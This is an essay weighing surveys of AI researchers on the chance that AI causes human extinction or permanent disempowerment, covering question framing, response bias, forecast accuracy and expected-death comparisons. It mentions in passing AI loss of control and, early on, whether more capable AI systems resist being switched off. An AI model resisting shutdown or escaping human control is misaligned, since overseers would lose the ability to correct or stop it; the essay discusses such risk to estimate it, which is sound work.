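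Research is more valuable when a credence is unstable. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 units and would completely prevent a disaster that would cause a loss of 100. At a credence of 15%, the measure is worth buying, since the expected loss without it is 15. Now suppose a test can identify the right model in the divided panel 80% of the time, whichever model that is. There is a 71% chance that the result will contradict the worried members, which would lower the credence to about 4%, too low to justify the measure. Someone who tests first expects to lose about 5.9 units in total instead of 10, so the test is worth up to 4.1 units if the result comes in time to act. For the united panel, the same test is worth nothing because no result would change the decision.

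The research has to be about something the two sides would predict differently, such as whether more capable AI systems resist being switched off. Unstable credences also go out of date faster, and the latest published survey answers are from 2023.

Lewis recommends stating a precise probability and how far one expects it to move. A person who defers to the divided panel could say "15%, but one good test could move me to 4% or 41%". They would still base today's decisions on 15%.

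Someone who accepts the rough split of the survey answers, but has no idea how likely each side is to be right, might instead hold a range of credences from 2% to 32%. Lohn favours something like this because most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance, not randomness. However, a range doesn't determine how much to spend on a safety measure that is worth buying at 32% but not at 2%. The person needs a further rule, such as preparing for the upper end, and that rule may affect the decision more than the survey does.

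## How the wording of the questions changes the answers

Researchers' answers depend partly on the wording of the survey questions. Sometimes a change in wording or format changes the answers even though the question is still about the same thing, which is called a framing effect. In other cases, the answers change because the new wording describes a different event. Someone who defers to the researchers has to correct for framing effects, but when the events differ, they only have to decide which event they want to know about.

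### Naming a cause

In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 10% for the loss-of-control question and 5% for the general one, although the loss-of-control question describes a narrower event. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent. AI Impacts suggests that the two random groups may have differed by chance, or that the answers may reflect representativeness, the tendency to judge how probable a description is by how well it fits one's picture of such events. For example, a flood caused by an earthquake can seem more likely than a flood from any cause, because the earthquake makes the story easier to believe.

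Chance was a reasonable explanation for the gap between the two versions in 2022, when only about 150 people answered each. The means were 4.8 percentage points apart, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 15. In 2023, 1,321 people answered one version and 661 the other, and the means were 3.2 points apart. Chance would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in 100 if the answers to both versions were about equally spread out. So the effect is probably real, but it is small. It looks larger in the medians because answers cluster at 5% and 10%.

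Two explanations besides representativeness remain. The general question mentions only "future AI advances", and a respondent who has only a minute to answer may not think of loss of control unless the question mentions it. Some people may also have misread the loss-of-control question as asking how likely extinction is *if* humans can't control AI, which would justify a higher answer. AI Impacts tested its questions on people who talked through their thinking as they answered, so widespread misreading is unlikely, but a few percent of respondents could still have misread the question this way.

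If naming the cause reminded people of a danger they had overlooked, the answer to the general question is too low and should rise to at least 10%. If naming it made a vivid story seem more likely than it is, the 10% should come down. The surveys can't show which happened, so a reader who uses medians should allow for anything from 5% to 10%.

### Tasks, occupations and dates

Framing effects were much larger on questions about timing. In 2023, 1,714 respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines in terms of *tasks*, would arrive. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. The combined forecast of the 774 who answered about every *occupation* didn't reach 50% until 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

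The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, so chance can't explain it. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question, unlike the HLMI question, followed questions about particular jobs, including one asking respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a very hard case may well expect full automation to take longer.

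The format of the answer matters too. Half the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of each milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within certain numbers of years, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40. The chance of HLMI reached 50% after 17 years in the first format and after 34 in the second. The software assigned people to the two groups at random, yet the groups disagree about whether HLMI is more likely than not within 20 years. Asking about fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, uses the same two formats for its forecasts.

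Changing the wording doesn't always change the answers. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents saw an extra example of AI safety research, about bias, and it had no effect on how much they thought society should prioritize such research.

The timing effects also change any estimate of risk that depends on when HLMI arrives. Suppose someone wants the chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 and eventually leads to disaster, and they accept 5% as the chance of disaster once HLMI exists. The forecast for tasks puts the chance of arrival by 2047 at 50%, so the result is 50% × 5%, or 2.5%. The forecast for occupations reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. If it rises steadily in between, it is at roughly 15% in 2047, and the result is about 0.8%.

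They also give a rough idea of how far wording can shift this group's answers. Going from 15% to 50% multiplies the odds almost sixfold. If the wording had distorted the extinction answers by as much, the undistorted figure could be as low as about 1% or as high as about 23%. The wording effects measured on the extinction questions themselves have been much smaller.

### The "1-in-X" experiment

The largest framing effect on this subject comes from a survey of the public that was part of the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on various dangers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For comparison, the institute asked 912 college graduates the same questions. Their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause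 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure was between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

The institute then asked the same sample a different version of the question. This time, people first saw ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave the chance of extinction by 2100 by filling in the X in "1-in-X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which made the latter less likely than a given newborn becoming president. The median for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000.

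The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show what caused the fall. It may have been the examples or the "1-in-X" format. People mostly see percentages used for fairly common events, such as rain, and long odds used for lotteries, so the format alone could suggest what size of number to give. Being asked a second time may also have made people doubt their first answer.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024). When his team removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on it. Karger thinks these people may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may just have wanted to say that the risk is very low. Either way, 1 in 30 million isn't the public's considered estimate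 of the risk.

Examples can also make people more accurate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, and Karger said the true figure was about 1 in 50,000. Lightning helps with bee stings because both are rare accidents that kill people one at a time. It is much harder to know which comparison would help with AI. Karger's team has been testing different formats on events with known probabilities, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce better answers for rare events.

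As of Karger's interview in September 2024, his team had not tried the "1-in-X" version on experts or superforecasters. A year later, Grace still knew of only one study that had found such an effect. The follow-up with the shorter list is the closest to a replication, and it used the same kind of respondents.

### Whether 5% could mean a tiny number

If researchers responded like the college graduates, their 5% might mean a chance of one in many millions. Grace thinks this is unlikely and gives several reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ.

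Grace argues that someone who means 0.0001%, but feels they should enter a whole number, would naturally write 0 or 1, not 5. This is convincing for people with a specific tiny number in mind, but less so for people who only feel that extinction is unlikely and then look for a percentage that sounds small. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. She told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and would err on the side of a low estimate, then put the chance of extinction at perhaps 15%. The graduates' answers in the experiment are also a problem for Grace's argument. Half of them answered 5% or more for extinction from all causes, and many of the same people presumably gave a tiny number later.

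Grace also asks what answers of 10% and 50% mean if 5% really means less than 1%. Many respondents gave the higher figures. It would be strange if they meant them literally while everyone who wrote 5% was thinking of one in a million, because true opinions would then form a large group above 10% and another near zero, with almost nobody in between.

This is her best argument, but it works better for the mean than for the median. On the general extinction question in 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. If they meant what they wrote and the other 53% all meant practically zero, the median would be practically zero. Assuming the answers below 10% averaged about 2%, the mean would fall only from about 16% to 15%. A less extreme assumption would also lower the median. On the overall-impact question, if just over two in five of those who answered between 5% and 10% meant something far smaller,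 the median would drop below 5%.

Her third point is that the effect is extreme and surprising, and has been found only once, in a different population. Grace and colleagues add that researchers' quantitative training may make them less susceptible. But nobody has tried the experiment on researchers, so the lack of other findings means little. Training also doesn't prevent every mistake. In 2023 the team discarded logically impossible timing answers from 206 of 2,752 respondents.

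The tournament offers better evidence that experts are less easily swayed. Its participants spent four months discussing dangers with people whose estimates were often far from their own, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, though, which is a large change for most purposes but tiny next to a factor of 600,000. The tournament never gave them a "1-in-X" question, which might have moved them further.

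Finally, Grace argues that if thinking about rare events made people's estimates fall sharply, those who had thought most about AI risk should give the lowest estimates, since they would have come across other rare events along the way. They give somewhat higher estimates instead, though the selection effect that complicates other comparisons with this group also weakens this argument.

Together, these replies make it unlikely that most researchers who wrote 5% meant one in a million, but some may have. The AI Impacts team could find out by giving a random group of researchers the "1-in-X" version in a future survey, preferably varying the examples and the format separately.

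### How much to correct

In the meantime, a reader has to decide how much weight to give the possibility that the researchers' true opinion is far below 5%. The combined probability depends heavily on the rule used to pool the two estimates. The table pools 5% with 0.000005%, a figure a million times smaller.

| Weight on the smaller figure | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.95% | 4.4% |
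| 10% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.005% |

With equal weights, the two rules differ by a factor of 500. The linear pool is the right choice if researchers really believe one of the two figures, and the weight on the smaller figure is then the probability that they believe that one. To get below 1% this way, a reader would have to be more than 80% confident that researchers really believe the smaller figure even when they answer in percentages, which is hard to reconcile with the many answers above 10%.

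The geometric mean suits someone who thinks both formats distort the same underlying opinion by similar factors, with percentages pushing answers up and rare examples pushing them down. No evidence suggests that the two distortions are the same size. The result also depends largely on which examples are listed. If the rarest example had been lightning, and people had again chosen the lowest number on offer, the smaller figure would have been 1 in 300,000. The equally weighted geometric mean would then have been about 0.04%, eight times higher than before, while the linear pool would still have been 2.5%.

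For these reasons, the linear pool is the better rule here. A weight of around 10% on the smaller figure seems generous, given how little we know about researchers' reactions to such questions. That lowers 5% to 4.5%, a smaller adjustment than most others a reader has to consider.

### Extinction or disempowerment

Asking about a different event can legitimately change the answer by a large factor. In the tournament, AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, four times their figure for extinction. Superforecasters gave 2%, about five times their figure for extinction. These answers are consistent, since far more things could kill a tenth of humanity than could kill everyone.

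The AI Impacts questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so the probability of extinction alone must be lower than the answers, unless respondents gave no weight to disempowerment. If extinction accounts for half of a 5% answer, its probability is 2.5%, and if it accounts for a fifth, 1%. Readers can't work out that share from the tournament's answers, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is different from disempowerment. Humanity might fully recover from such a disaster, and people could lose all control over their future without anyone being killed.

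Grace and colleagues observe that the answers to the extinction questions were close to those for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" on the overall-impact question. They think this may mean that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or permanent disempowerment. That would help to interpret the overall-impact question, but it wouldn't show how the probability divides between extinction and disempowerment. Grace also warns that "extinction" may bring to mind different causes from "disempowerment". Two people might both write 5% when one is picturing an engineered virus and the other a slow transfer of power to machines.

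The combined figure suits a reader who is deciding how seriously to take the risk and considers the two outcomes about equally bad, but a reader who wants to know how likely it is that everyone will die needs a lower one. The tournament's 3% is for extinction alone, and only by 2100, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the researchers' 5%.

### Within a century or at any time

Adding the 100-year limit barely changed the answers. In 2023 the mean was 14.4% with the limit and 16.2% without it, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

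Respondents may think that if AI is going to destroy humanity, it will almost certainly do so within a century. This fits the forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but it fits poorly with the occupation forecast, which implies nearly a 50% chance that full automation takes more than 100 years or never happens. Or respondents may have barely noticed the time limit, which comes at the end of the question.

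The time limit in a question seems to affect some sceptics' answers a great deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the sceptics put the risk by 2100 at about 0.1%, but they saw a 30% chance that within 1,000 years AI would cause either extinction or a halving of the population with a large drop in wellbeing. The worried group put that chance at 40%. The longer-term question also covers more outcomes, so it isn't clear how much of the 300-fold difference in the sceptics' answers comes from the time limit. Still, their 0.1% doesn't mean they think AI will never be dangerous.

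### With or without assuming HLMI

The 5% from the overall-impact question assumes HLMI, so a reader who gives HLMI a 90% chance of ever existing should lower it to 4.5%. The worried participants and the sceptics in the 2023 project also both gave a similar technology around a 90% chance of existing by 2100. That technology was AI that surpasses human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant areas.

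Weaker AI could also cause a disaster, so the total is slightly above 4.5%. A 1% chance of disaster without HLMI, for example, would add 10% × 1%, or 0.1 percentage points, for a total of 4.6%. This is close to the 5% that researchers gave directly in answer to the general extinction question.

The means don't match nearly as well. In 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI arrives, was 9%. If HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving, this contributes 8.1% to the overall risk, but the general extinction question had a mean of 16.2%. For the assumption about HLMI to explain the difference, disaster would have to be 81% likely if HLMI never arrives, which is absurd.

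Some respondents may have counted permanent disempowerment as "on balance bad" rather than "extremely bad" in the overall-impact question. The format probably matters too, because dividing 100% among five outcomes makes people think about the good ones, whereas the extinction question draws their attention to a single disaster. A respondent who split the probability evenly would also give the worst outcome less in the five-outcome question, because it has more options. A reader who uses means therefore has to choose between about 8% and 16%, and for most readers that choice will matter far more than their doubts about whether HLMI will ever exist.

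## Whether the respondents represent the field and forecast well

A reader who adopts the 5% is trusting the survey's respondents. Their answers don't represent the field's opinion if they aren't typical of machine-learning researchers, and the field's opinion is weak evidence about extinction risk if they are poor at predicting what AI will do.

### How missing answers could raise the median

In 2023 about 15% of the invited researchers responded, and 58% of the answers to the overall-impact question gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. The survey would have produced the same figures if only half of all those invited would have answered 5% or higher, but 17.4% of that half responded and 12.6% of the other half did. If the gap between the two response rates were any larger, the true median would be below 5%.

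The general rule uses the odds of finding someone at or above a given probability rather than below it:

true odds = observed odds × (response rate of the less worried / response rate of the more worried)

The table shows how large the bias would have to be to hide three other medians.

| Question | True median | Bias needed to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impact, 2023 | Below 5% | People at 5% or more were over 1.38 times as likely to respond as the rest |
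| Overall impact, 2022 | 0% | People above 0% were at least 3 times as likely to respond as the rest |
| General extinction, 2023 | 10% or more | People below 10% were at least 1.13 times as likely to respond as the rest |

A small bias in either direction could therefore have moved the median off 5%, but only a very large one could have produced that figure if the true median were zero. The mean is less sensitive to such bias. Suppose again that the 47% who gave at least 10% on the general extinction question averaged 32%, and the others averaged 2%. If the more worried group had been twice as likely to respond, the true mean would be about 11% instead of 16%.

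### People who started but didn't finish

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace works out how much people who quit the 2023 survey could have distorted the medians at worst. Suppose 100 people start the survey, ranked from least to most concerned, so the true median is at about the 50th person. If the five least concerned quit, that person becomes 45th of 95, near the 47.5th percentile of the remaining answers. If the least concerned 5% of those 95 then skip the extinction question, the same person is about 40th of 90, near the 45th percentile. The answers at both percentiles are still 5%, so quitting and skipping can't have produced the 2023 medians.

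The same reasoning is less reassuring for 2022, when only 73% finished. Of the 738 respondents that year, 179 didn't answer the overall-impact question. If those 179 were the least concerned, the median for all 738 would be at the 34th percentile of the answers received. A quarter of those answers were 0% and 48% were at least 10%, so the 34th percentile is above zero but may well be below 5%.

Quitting could also have inflated the 2022 mean of 14%, but it explains at most part of the fall to 9% a year later. If all 179 people who quit had answered 0%, the 2022 mean would still have been 10.6%.

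### People who never started

Grace's calculation doesn't cover the 85% of invited researchers who gave no answers at all. Because they are more than half of the group, their answers alone could put the median at zero, so the worst case has no useful limit. The evidence about them is indirect.

Grace estimates that about 15% of the people who looked at any questions, or about 490 people, left without answering. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many had probably left before reaching it. If all 490 were less concerned than everyone who stayed, the true median on the overall-impact question would be at about the 41st percentile of the recorded answers, just below the point where answers reach 5%.

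Most of the others could judge the survey's subject only from the invitation, which described it as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The invitation linked to earlier surveys, but Grace says those pages don't make extinction prominent. Some people may have recognised AI Impacts and guessed that the survey would ask about risk, but the team found that invitations with different logos and affiliations had similar response rates.

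Researchers who work on AI safety were probably keener than most to take part, and a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs. Even if these were the most worried 10.3% of all respondents, removing them all would only move the overall-impact median to the current 45th percentile, which is still 5%. The median on the extinction questions was also 5% among people who had thought "little" or "very little" about the subject, and they are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey to publicise the danger.

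That is good evidence that worried researchers weren't especially likely to respond, but it doesn't rule out sceptics staying away, as Dietterich did after reading the questions. Grace knows of a few such cases. A very small informal poll suggested that people who decline because of their opinions might make up 10% of non-respondents, or 8.5% of everyone invited, though she doubts there are that many. If all of them would have answered 0% and the other non-respondents are like the respondents, the median for everyone invited would be at about the 45th percentile of the respondents' answers, which is again 5%.

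The team also looked up demographic details for many nonrespondents. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They were only about a tenth of those invited, so their lower participation can't have changed the results much. People who had been undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher extinction probabilities, so a representative survey would have included more people from this more worried group.

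An invitation about the future of AI progress may still appeal most to people who expect a lot of progress, and they might give higher probabilities to both very good and very bad outcomes. None of Grace's checks would detect this bias, which could plausibly make researchers whose estimates are 5% or higher 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest. The field's true median may therefore be somewhat below 5%, though it is unlikely to be close to zero.

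### The survey in which 3% named existential risk

In June and July 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed a broader group. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe how they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site since 2020, without offering payment. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, about 4% of the number invited. (Their own response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started.)

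O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems follow human values and direction. The most common worry was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers see AI as a normal technology. They also criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they had special insight into the future.

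A researcher could answer both surveys truthfully, even though the results seem to contradict each other. Someone might see a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance that fake videos will damage elections, and name fake videos as their main worry because that harm is almost certain and has already begun. If every researcher thought this way, the median extinction probability would be 5% and nobody would name extinction as their top worry. The share naming extinction could also be 3% if the other 97% thought extinction impossible. So we can infer almost nothing about the median from that 3%.

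The 2023 respondents had similar priorities. Grace and colleagues report that more than half thought "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about AI spreading misinformation, strengthening authoritarian rulers and worsening inequality. In the UCL survey, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, but people who see large benefits can also see serious danger. Of the 2,352 AI scientists surveyed by Bao and colleagues, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues consider that survey more robust than the 2023 one.

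The UCL result is still relevant. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who believed the 5% and ranked dangers by expected deaths would put extinction first. Either most researchers don't rank dangers that way, or many of them give the 5% when asked but rarely think about it otherwise. The second possibility is a reason to give the 5% less weight, though it doesn't favour a higher or a lower figure.

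The UCL team didn't ask for a probability, so their survey can't provide an alternative to the 5%. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they say the answers are valuable for showing current perceptions of risk, not for predictive power.

### Whether answers from 2023 still speak for the field

People still rely on the 2023 answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares 241 AI models with human experts, using the 1,321 answers to the general extinction question as its benchmark.

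Researchers may have become more worried since then. In the 2024 UCL survey, about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew (2025). In the November 2026 survey that Sandle reported, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a stronger position than opposing maximum speed, and a larger share took it. But the two surveys used different questions, and non-response can distort either result. Researchers can also favour slowing down because they are concerned about jobs or the concentration of power.

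In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies also warned of a "real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Some researchers have given very high probabilities of human extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

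These statements can't replace a survey, because unconcerned people have little reason to sign a warning or announce a probability. But they show that serious worry is common among people who build the most advanced systems, a group that surveys of published authors may represent less and less well. O'Donovan and colleagues note that AI research was rapidly becoming privatised when they ran their survey. The field would probably give higher probabilities today than the 2023 figures, but nothing published so far shows how much higher.

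### The milestone forecasts

Researchers' forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than their extinction probabilities. In 2023 each respondent gave forecasts for four of 39 tasks, so each task got about 250 forecasts. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. The combined forecast gave all but six tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

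One of the six tasks was solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). Researchers had expected AI to have an even chance of doing this only after 2033, but the solution came less than three years after the survey. Since the definition allows a lab up to a year to do the task, it may have been feasible even earlier. AI has now also done another of the six, proving theorems good enough to publish.

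A milestone that arrives early doesn't necessarily mean the forecasters were wrong, because half of all milestones should arrive before their even-chance dates. But these two were among the tasks that researchers expected to take longest. Respondents also expected automating the job of AI researcher to be one of the later milestones, whereas the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The companies may be wrong, and they have an interest in saying it.

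Researchers haven't always underestimated the speed of progress. For 15 of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than respondents did in 2016. Their date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by just one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out. Researchers seem to have reacted to progress more than they anticipated it. Their combined forecast did allow for very fast progress, since it gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027.

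### The tournament's accuracy check

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a more systematic test, because its 169 experts and superforecasters also answered short-term questions. At the end of the tournament, the experts put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the superforecasters put it at 9%, according to Longterm Wiki. The gap was proportionally larger for extinction caused by AI, which the experts put at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%.

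By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and four of those 38 were about AI. For these four, the table shows the probabilities each group had given to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
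| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This could inform how much weight to give each group's extinction forecast. With equal weights, the linear pool of the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1.7%. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, and the pool would rise to almost 3%. But they all came from the same rapid improvement in AI models, so it makes more sense to treat them as one surprise. Going by the averages, that surprise favours the experts by about 2.5 to 1, which gives a pool of about 2.3%.

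Even this smaller adjustment may favor the experts too much. They also expected more progress than the superforecasters did in the two climate technologies the institute discusses, which made them less accurate. For example, experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts' advantage on AI may therefore come partly from a habit of expecting technology to advance quickly.

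Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the risk of disaster. One result favoured the sceptics. Longterm Wiki notes that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk, though it isn't clear that this skill makes someone a better judge of extinction risk.

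Other results support deferring to a group. Educated members of the public did far worse than the participants, by about the gap between the 3rd percentile and the median. The median of the participants' forecasts was also much more accurate than individual forecasts. However, individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends. That rule can't be used for extinction, because there is no trend to extend.

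### From errors about speed to extinction

Researchers can misjudge how quickly AI will improve and still be right about whether people will keep control of it. A proof about fluid flow shows what an AI system can do, but very little about what it would do if nobody could stop it. The general extinction question also has no time limit, so if HLMI arrives in 2030 instead of 2047, any disaster it causes would come sooner but wouldn't necessarily be more likely.

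The main reason to think speed matters is that rapid progress leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median answer was 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists agreed that having less time to adapt makes faster progress riskier.

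These answers suggest how unexpectedly rapid progress could change someone's estimate. Suppose an expert accepts both medians and considers only these two scenarios. If the expert gives rapid progress a one-in-ten chance, the risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%. If the expert then raises that chance to six in ten, the risk becomes 6.8%, about 2.4 times as high. Multiplying the surveyed researchers' 5% by the same factor gives about 12%. This is only a rough guide, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is much more likely than extinction and may depend on speed in a different way.

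The surveyed researchers didn't react this way between 2022 and 2023. Their expected date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, but their answers to the general extinction question barely changed. Only 149 people answered in 2022, but that is enough to rule out a doubling of the mean. Perhaps respondents don't think speed affects the danger much. Or they may not connect the two unless a question presents a slow future and a fast one together, as the 2026 survey did.

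Errors about speed also make the researchers look less reliable, which is a reason to give their answers less weight. For a sceptic, this lowers the all-things-considered credence, whereas correcting the answers for those errors may raise it. Suppose a sceptic's own figure is 0.1% and the researchers' is 5%. If the poor forecasts persuade the sceptic to cut the researchers' weight from nine tenths to a half, the sceptic's all-things-considered credence drops from 4.5% to about 2.5%. But if the sceptic also thinks researchers who had foreseen the speed of progress would have said 10%, it rises to about 5%. A sceptic who only cuts the weight is treating the researchers' mistakes as a reason to worry less, although the mistakes of recent years were mostly about how soon powerful AI would arrive.

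## Whether a median of five percent calls for serious concern

A reader who ends up with a credence near 5% still has to decide what to make of it. Some people find the figure reassuring, since it leaves a 95% chance that nothing of the kind will happen. People who find it alarming tend to reason like this:

1. A modest person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or something as bad is about 5%.
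2. Societies refuse to tolerate much smaller risks of much smaller disasters.
3. A risk far above what societies tolerate elsewhere calls for serious concern.

Serious concern here means treating the risk as a problem that deserves a good deal of attention and money. Someone can be seriously concerned without wanting AI development to stop.

### Expected deaths

With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths. A 0.5% chance still means 40 million, and a 0.1% chance means eight million, slightly more than the roughly seven million recorded deaths from Covid-19.

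The surveys' 5% also covers permanent disempowerment, which might kill nobody. If only a fifth of that probability is for literal extinction, the expected deaths fall to 80 million. Different defensible pooling rules give averages from about 0.8% to 16%, or 64 million to 1.3 billion expected deaths. None of these numbers is small, so the argument holds even if the first premise isn't exactly right.

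### How 5% compares with accepted risks

Regulators usually set risk limits per year. The researchers' median answer to the 100-year extinction question was 5%, or about one in 2,000 a year if the risk is constant. That is about five times the limit in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which allows an industrial hazard to add at most one in 10,000 a year to a member of the public's risk of death. A tenth of the researchers' figure would be one in 20,000 a year, which is within the limit, although under the guide operators should still keep reducing such risks wherever reasonably practicable.

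The gap is much wider for limits that depend on how many people would die at once. Under the same guide, an accident that could kill 50 people is intolerable if its chance exceeds one in 5,000 a year. Extinction would kill 160 million times as many. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the dams in the American West, sees a growing case for repairs once a dam's expected toll exceeds one death per thousand years. If the researchers' 5% is read as the chance of extinction within a century, the expected toll averages four million deaths a year.

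These are rules for regulated hazards. Governments have tolerated nuclear arsenals for decades without showing that the danger falls within any such limit, so the second premise describes official standards better than it describes state behavior.

Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to the pandemic, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount. But US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, removing a 5% risk of death is worth $500,000 per person, almost six times annual US GDP per head.

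### Whether this is Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a probability by an enormous loss can lead to silly conclusions. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives in return. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but however low a probability you give the promise, the stranger can raise the number of lives until handing over the wallet looks like a good bet. Most people conclude that something goes wrong when a tiny probability is multiplied by a stake with no upper limit.

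A 5% chance is one in 20, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. Extinction would kill the eight billion people now alive. The case for serious concern therefore doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a stake that can be made arbitrarily large.

Some arguments about extinction do come closer to the mugging. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert describe a paper in which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save far more lives in expectation than the best charities working on present-day problems. A reduction that small would save only 80 of the people alive today in expectation, so the argument relies on the vast number of people who might live in the future. The case for concern at 5% doesn't count those future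 people.

A person deciding what to do may still face a tiny probability, because what matters to that decision is how much their own efforts would change the risk. Someone who expects to lower it by one in a billion would save eight lives in expectation, but will almost certainly make no difference. Voters also have a tiny chance of changing the outcome, and few people think voting is like paying Pascal's mugger. A government or a large company could change the risk by enough that the probability would no longer be tiny.

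### Whether a soft probability should count for less

The researchers' 5% is a median of guesses. Someone might accept it as their best estimate and still think it should influence decisions less than a 5% that an insurer calculated from records.

A person could discount the five percent because it is a soft probability, but halving it still leaves 200 million expected deaths. They should also halve the probability that AI will cure diseases or make everyone rich, which is just as soft.

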